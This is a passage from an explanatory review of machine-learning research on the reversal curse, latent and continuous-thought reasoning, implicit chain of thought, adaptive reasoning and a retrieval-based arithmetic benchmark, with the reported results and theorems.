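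They then added sentences that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Other researchers had introduced this *Identity Bridge* to help models combine two facts. It gives no information about who is married to whom, but it changes which table training arrives at. For a single couple, leaving out the relation words, the table looks like this:

| Input | Answer Alice | Answer Bob |
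|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 (identity) | 1 (husband) |
| Bob | ? | 1 (identity) |

Three entries are again 1, and the nuclear norm is lowest when the fourth is also 1, so the model can now get from Bob to Alice. Without the identity sentences, the two identity entries are 0 and the norm is lowest when the missing entry is also 0, which is the reversal curse. Ma and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer trained with the bridge gives the right reverse answer the highest score. Their proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband", which idealises what earlier training produces. The model therefore starts with the information that the relations are inverses, which the 2024 model could not use.

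Ma and colleagues tested the method on a real language model by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 100 randomly matched couples. With forward facts alone, the model answered almost none of the reverse questions. With the bridge, its success rate was 40 per cent according to their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and about 50 per cent according to the current version of the paper.

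The success rate depended heavily on the length of the names. It was almost 100 per cent when each "name" was a number that formed a single token, about 50 per cent for two-token names and 10 per cent for three-token names. Many real names and titles are longer. The success rate also varied between 12 and 55 per cent with the strength of *weight decay*, a setting that keeps weights small during training.

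The wording also matters. "The name of Alice is Alice" produced no successful reversals in Llama. The model learned to copy the name in the question and often answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The reported result came from using "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and six copies of each forward fact. This sentence adds no new information, but it nearly states the reversed fact, since replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gives the test answer. Someone who can write it for every fact could usually write the reversed fact as well.

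The practical gain is therefore small, but the new theorem matters because it shows that neither the architecture nor left-to-right prediction makes the curse unavoidable. Many researchers had thought the curse was inherent in models that predict text from left to right, unless the training data included the reversed facts. The 2024 theorem still holds for the model and data it covers.

Other remedies make larger changes to the training or the model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) attributed the curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of the same concept, and overcame it with a different model design. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found signs that even when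 a remedy works, models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries.

### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden words from the words on both sides, rather than predicting text from left to right, and they suffer less from the reversal curse. Part of the explanation is that training sometimes hides "Tom" in the sentence about John, so the model learns to recover Tom from John. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this is incomplete because the blank comes before "John" in training but after it in the reverse question.

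In their one-layer model, the support for "Tom" from "John" is a stored weight multiplied by the blank's attention to "John". Many transformers encode position only as the distance and direction between tokens, which affects attention but not the stored weight. The same weight therefore supports "Tom" whether "John" comes before or after the blank, as long as the blank's attention to "John" remains high enough.

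After training on forward examples only, a one-layer masked model correctly answered 34 to 56 per cent of reverse questions, depending on sequence length, while a one-layer left-to-right model answered none. The masked model's accuracy depended heavily on how it encoded position. With ten-token sequences, its reverse accuracy was 11.5 per cent when the encoding gave each token's absolute position, 43.1 per cent with the relative encoding common in today's models, and 99.8 per cent with a simpler relative encoding.

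Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the reverse answer stays at chance when training never strengthens the weight it needs. Jeon and colleagues supported this explanation by showing that the answer improves when training strengthens that weight. Their theory does not cover how a model learns that two relations are inverses. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, reverse answers became steadily more probable during forward-only training but remained less probable than forward ones. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist in such models. One proposed explanation is that names split into several tokens, which fits the Identity Bridge's poor results on long names.

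### How larger models fare

In large commercial models, the gap between direct and reverse recall is now much smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-4, although the questions differ. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models, and all but one recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent directly and 74 per cent in reverse. Letting the models reason before answering narrowed the gap. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

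With multiple-choice questions, the reverse form was no harder than the direct one. The study concludes that the models have the association in both directions and that the problem is recall. But multiple choice puts the answer in the prompt. A model that has stored only the link from Tom to John can start from Tom, one of the options, and follow the link forwards, so the result is also compatible with one-way weights. Large training sets may also hide the reversal curse, because they often state well-known facts in both directions.

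That problem does not arise with newly taught facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about such facts before answering. The training helped considerably with conclusions that combine several facts. It helped somewhat on the original reversal curse data, where ordinary training had failed completely, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best.

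## Reasoning without written steps, and reasoning with tools, 2025 to 2026

Written reasoning takes a lot of computation because every token requires another pass through the network. In tests by Su and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged about 580 tokens per maths problem. In his work on efficiency, the second theme of his dissertation, Zhu tries to keep the benefit of these steps while using less computation.

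### Compressing the opening steps

Su and colleagues replaced the opening of each written solution with learned codes. A separate network, trained first, turns each run of 16 tokens into a vector, rounds it to the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors, and uses that vector's number as a new token, or code. A decoder has to rebuild the original text from these codes, so they must retain most of its content. The language model then trains on solutions that begin with codes and continue in words. The number of codes varies at random from 0 to 16, replacing up to 256 tokens, which helps the model adapt to them.

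The models became more accurate and gave shorter responses. Across seven maths tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 33.4 to 37.9 per cent, and its responses shrank from 579 tokens to 514. Across three model sizes, responses were 17 per cent shorter on average. The reduction was far smaller than one might expect from 16-to-1 compression because the later steps stay in words. The most striking gain in the abstract, 13.3 percentage points on questions from China's university entrance exam, amounts to four more right answers on a 30-question test.

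Replacing all the written steps at once cut the same model's average score to 15 per cent, and replacing them gradually hardly helped. The authors think the remaining words help the model connect the codes to the language it already knows. They acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, but note that the decoder can turn them back into text.

### One vector for many paths

With shorthand, the model still has to pick one token at each step, and only that token's vector goes back in. Continuous thought removes that choice. In Coconut, which Shibo Hao, Yuandong Tian and colleagues introduced in 2024, the network's whole output vector becomes the next input. People cannot read this reasoning directly because the model does not turn the vectors into text along the way, as *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) points out.

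In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) showed what such a vector could contain. They studied *graph reachability*, a task in which the prompt lists the arrows of a directed graph, a starting point and two candidate destinations, and the model must determine which destination can be reached from the start. Many chains of deduction have this form, with facts as points and inferences as arrows.

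Suppose the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→E, and the question is whether A leads to E or to F. A model that writes its steps must choose between B and C. If it picks B, it reaches D, a dead end, and has to go back.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that follows both routes at once. Each point has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The first layer copies the two ends of each arrow onto a marker that follows the arrow in the prompt. The second layer compares the current thought with the starting point of every arrow. Where the thought contains that point, the layer adds the arrow's endpoint to the thought. A final step removes faint noise, gives every point in the thought equal weight and rescales the vector to length 1. In the example, the thought contains these amounts of each point:

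| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First thought | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second thought | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first thought adds B and C to A. In the second, D is reached twice, from B and C, but ends up with the same weight as the other nodes reached. F stays at zero because no arrow leads to it. The model then chooses E because it has more weight in the last thought than the other candidate, 0.45 against 0. The paper calls such a vector a *superposition*, by analogy with quantum mechanics, though the computation is entirely classical.

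The same weights work for every graph up to a chosen size. The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between connected points. The paper compares this with a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem with on the order of n² written steps, where n is the number of points. For a graph with 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, that is at most ten thoughts compared with roughly a million tokens.

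However, n² is an upper bound, so that many written steps are enough, but far fewer might also work. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and list a matching lower bound as future work. For graphs with few arrows, a shorter method already seems to exist. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes a written search whose length is on the order of the number of arrows times log n. Transformers that learned to write it out were always right on random graphs without cycles, at every size tested from 5 to 35 points. With 1,000 points and 3,000 arrows, the search would take roughly 30,000 tokens.

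A thought is also much larger than a token. In the construction, its length grows with the vocabulary, which must include a token for every point. A single thought can update all the points at once. The theorem therefore shows that a small transformer can search in parallel with few sequential steps. It does not prove that written reasoning needs more steps, or that training would find these weights.

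The experiments address the second of these gaps. The authors trained a two-layer model from scratch on three- and four-step puzzles from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts but about 75 per cent with written steps, no better than with no steps at all. A 12-layer model with written steps reached only 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

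The trained model's thoughts resembled the construction, but their weights were uneven. Points within reach had more weight than others, those at the edge of the search had more still, and those on the correct route had the most. The model arrived at a similar strategy and was just as accurate when its training target was a random point at the edge of the search, which suggests that the uneven weights did not arise only because training always showed the correct route.

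### How training keeps several paths alive

A model can learn to follow many routes even though each training example shows only one. *Emergence of Superposition*, by Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, offers an explanation. It divides training into two stages. In *thought generation*, the model produces some thoughts without correction, then predicts the next point on the demonstrated route. In *prediction*, it learns to turn the last thought into an answer.

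The main quantity in the first stage is the *index-matching logit*, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start from points it contains. When μ is zero, the model ignores the graph's structure. The authors proved that μ changes in proportion to d − F(μ). The term d is the number of arrows into the correct next point from points already reached, and F(μ) is the average of the same count over all points, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. A higher μ favours points with many incoming arrows, so F rises with μ, and μ stops changing when F equals d.

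In the example above, suppose the demonstration is A→C→E and the model has reached A, B and C. One arrow leads from these points to E, and two lead to D. At μ = 0 the average is 0.79, below E's value of 1, so μ rises. It stops at about 0.89, where the model gives D about 1.7 times the probability of E. If μ were 10, D would be more than 300 times as probable, and the model would almost entirely discard the correct route because of a local feature unrelated to the answer.

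Surprisingly, training that shows a single route can keep μ bounded, but only if some other point has more incoming arrows than the correct one. If the demonstration ended at D, μ would grow without limit. It also does so if training rewards the total probability of all reachable points, because a higher μ always lowers the probability of the unreachable ones.

In the second stage, a point's score is the sum of a part proportional to its weight in the last thought and a bonus for being one of the two candidates. Only the correct candidate gets both. The authors proved that training balances the two parts so that this candidate scores highest, as long as the gap between its weight and the largest weight is not much bigger than in the training examples.

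The proofs assume that the first layer already copies the arrows correctly and that earlier thoughts are good superpositions. They also use linear attention, under which the next thought would include every reachable point for any positive μ. The concern that a large μ crowds out alternatives applies more to real transformers, whose attention exponentiates its scores, so this part of the explanation is an informal argument.

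In the experiment, the closest measurable equivalent of μ rose for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off, as predicted. It kept rising under a variant of the loss that rewards all reachable points. The model also extended its search to a third and fourth thought before it had trained on more than two. Its final accuracy was 96.2 per cent. The two parts of the answer score were predicted to grow indefinitely but levelled off after about five passes, perhaps because the real model was still adjusting its thoughts at the same time.

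### Whether larger models do this

Both experiments used two-layer models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tested the idea more widely and found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. In existing language models, whether fine-tuned for continuous thought or just given mixed vectors, the superposition collapsed or went unused. This is a serious limitation because most practical uses would start from an existing model. One of the paper's tests deleted the thoughts from fine-tuned models and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers to see how the models would have answered without them.

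The training method may make a difference. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) introduced a way to fine-tune models specifically for reasoning without written steps. On six maths benchmarks, the method outperformed fine-tuning on written steps, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. The paper's analysis also found several chains superposed in the model's latent reasoning.

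In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt et al. used reinforcement learning to train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason with mixtures of tokens. These models matched ordinary ones when given one attempt at each problem and did better when given 32. But the best results came from training with mixtures and then reasoning in ordinary words. Continuous thought may therefore be useful for training even when it saves nothing when the model answers.

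### Absorbing the steps into the network

A model can also learn with written steps that training gradually removes until the model answers directly, a method called *implicit chain of thought*. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) released in May, proves that this can work on *parity*. The input is n bits, and the model must determine whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd. Without intermediate steps, gradient-based methods of limited precision cannot learn parity from any practical amount of data.

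With 16 secret positions, the written solution gives the parity of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and then the answer. The original version of implicit chain of thought would remove these results one at a time, over 15 stages. Huang and colleagues remove a whole level at a time, which takes log₂ k stages for k secret positions, or four here. At each stage, one more layer of the network learns to compute one more level. The proof requires a little over n² examples per stage, up to a constant factor, and the finished model answers in a single pass. A four-layer model with 30 input bits reached 100 per cent accuracy, and each layer attended to the correct pairs.

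The simplified transformer has much of the solution built in. Preset gates assign each level to a layer, a mask lets each result depend only on lower levels, and a fixed function computes the parity of any two values. The training procedure also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every update so that small errors do not accumulate. The model still has to learn which earlier values to combine, which is what makes parity hard.

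In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) independently proved a similar result for a one-layer model, removing the steps one at a time. One layer is enough because their fixed function gives 0 for any even sum and 1 for any odd sum, so the attention only has to add up the right bits. Both papers describe their analysis as the first of its kind.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to track a changing state, such as the remainder of a running total, over 15 to 25 steps. After learning to work without writing the steps, four-layer models often answered almost perfectly on inputs like those in training. On inputs from a different distribution, they did much worse than models that wrote their steps, and in the runs shown, accuracy fell as training removed more steps. Wider networks learned to work without written steps more reliably than deeper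 ones. This suggests that the models had found shortcuts instead of carrying out the original steps one layer at a time. The theorem guarantees the right answer on every input, but Tsilivis and colleagues think this is mainly because it specifies in advance a function that real networks have to learn.

### Thinking only when the answer looks doubtful

A model can also save tokens by skipping the reasoning when a problem does not need it. *CopT* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the model draft an answer first and reason in ordinary words only if the draft looks unreliable. Zhu is the second of seven authors.

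The method tests a draft by computing its probability twice, first with the chosen words as the model's input and then with averages of all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities. If the draft is much less probable the second time, it depended on choices that could easily have gone another way. Under a simplifying assumption, the authors proved that the expected gap reflects only uncertainty that affects the answer, so uncertainty between two methods that lead to the same result would not require the model to reason again.

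The method needs no further training. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model used 961 tokens per problem instead of 2,138, and its accuracy rose slightly, to 96 per cent. On the 2025 AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent, but token use fell by only 1 per cent.

### Arithmetic with missing facts

All these problems come with the necessary facts in the prompt. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the facts they needed before solving a problem. They split each GSM8K problem into its question and its premises, and turned every premise into a separate document, such as a shop receipt. The model gets only the question and must search a database of 32,315 documents, which returns five at a time. To prevent models from simply searching for the main character, they removed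 the names from the text of 30 per cent of the documents. They kept only the 7,323 problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given all the relevant documents.

In September 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 68 per cent of a sample, GPT-5 67 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 13 per cent. GPT-5 found every relevant document in only 52 per cent of tasks, so most of its errors probably began with the search. Some of the problems may also be faulty, since no model solved 12 per cent of them. Newer scores are hard to find, and these are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

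The better models searched more: GPT-5 searched about ten times per problem and DeepSeek-V3 once. But when the authors told three weaker models to continue searching, their accuracy barely improved. To see what the extra searches lacked, the authors grouped the documents into 250 topics and matched each search to the nearest one. Accuracy was only weakly related to how often a model tried a new topic, and models that stayed on the same topic tended to do worse. Accuracy was most strongly related to *revisiting*, which means returning to an earlier topic after leaving it. But this result compares different models, and a stronger model might revisit more often and also be better for other reasons.

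Four models then received extra tools for thinking, exploring and revisiting. The revisit tool works exactly like the ordinary search, but models are told to use it to return to earlier queries. Adding tools consistently worked better than prompting the model to think more for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and about as well for Llama 4 Scout and Kimi K2. Across these trials, accuracy rose most where revisiting increased most. This is better evidence than the comparison between models because each model is compared with itself, but the extra instructions may also have helped in other ways.
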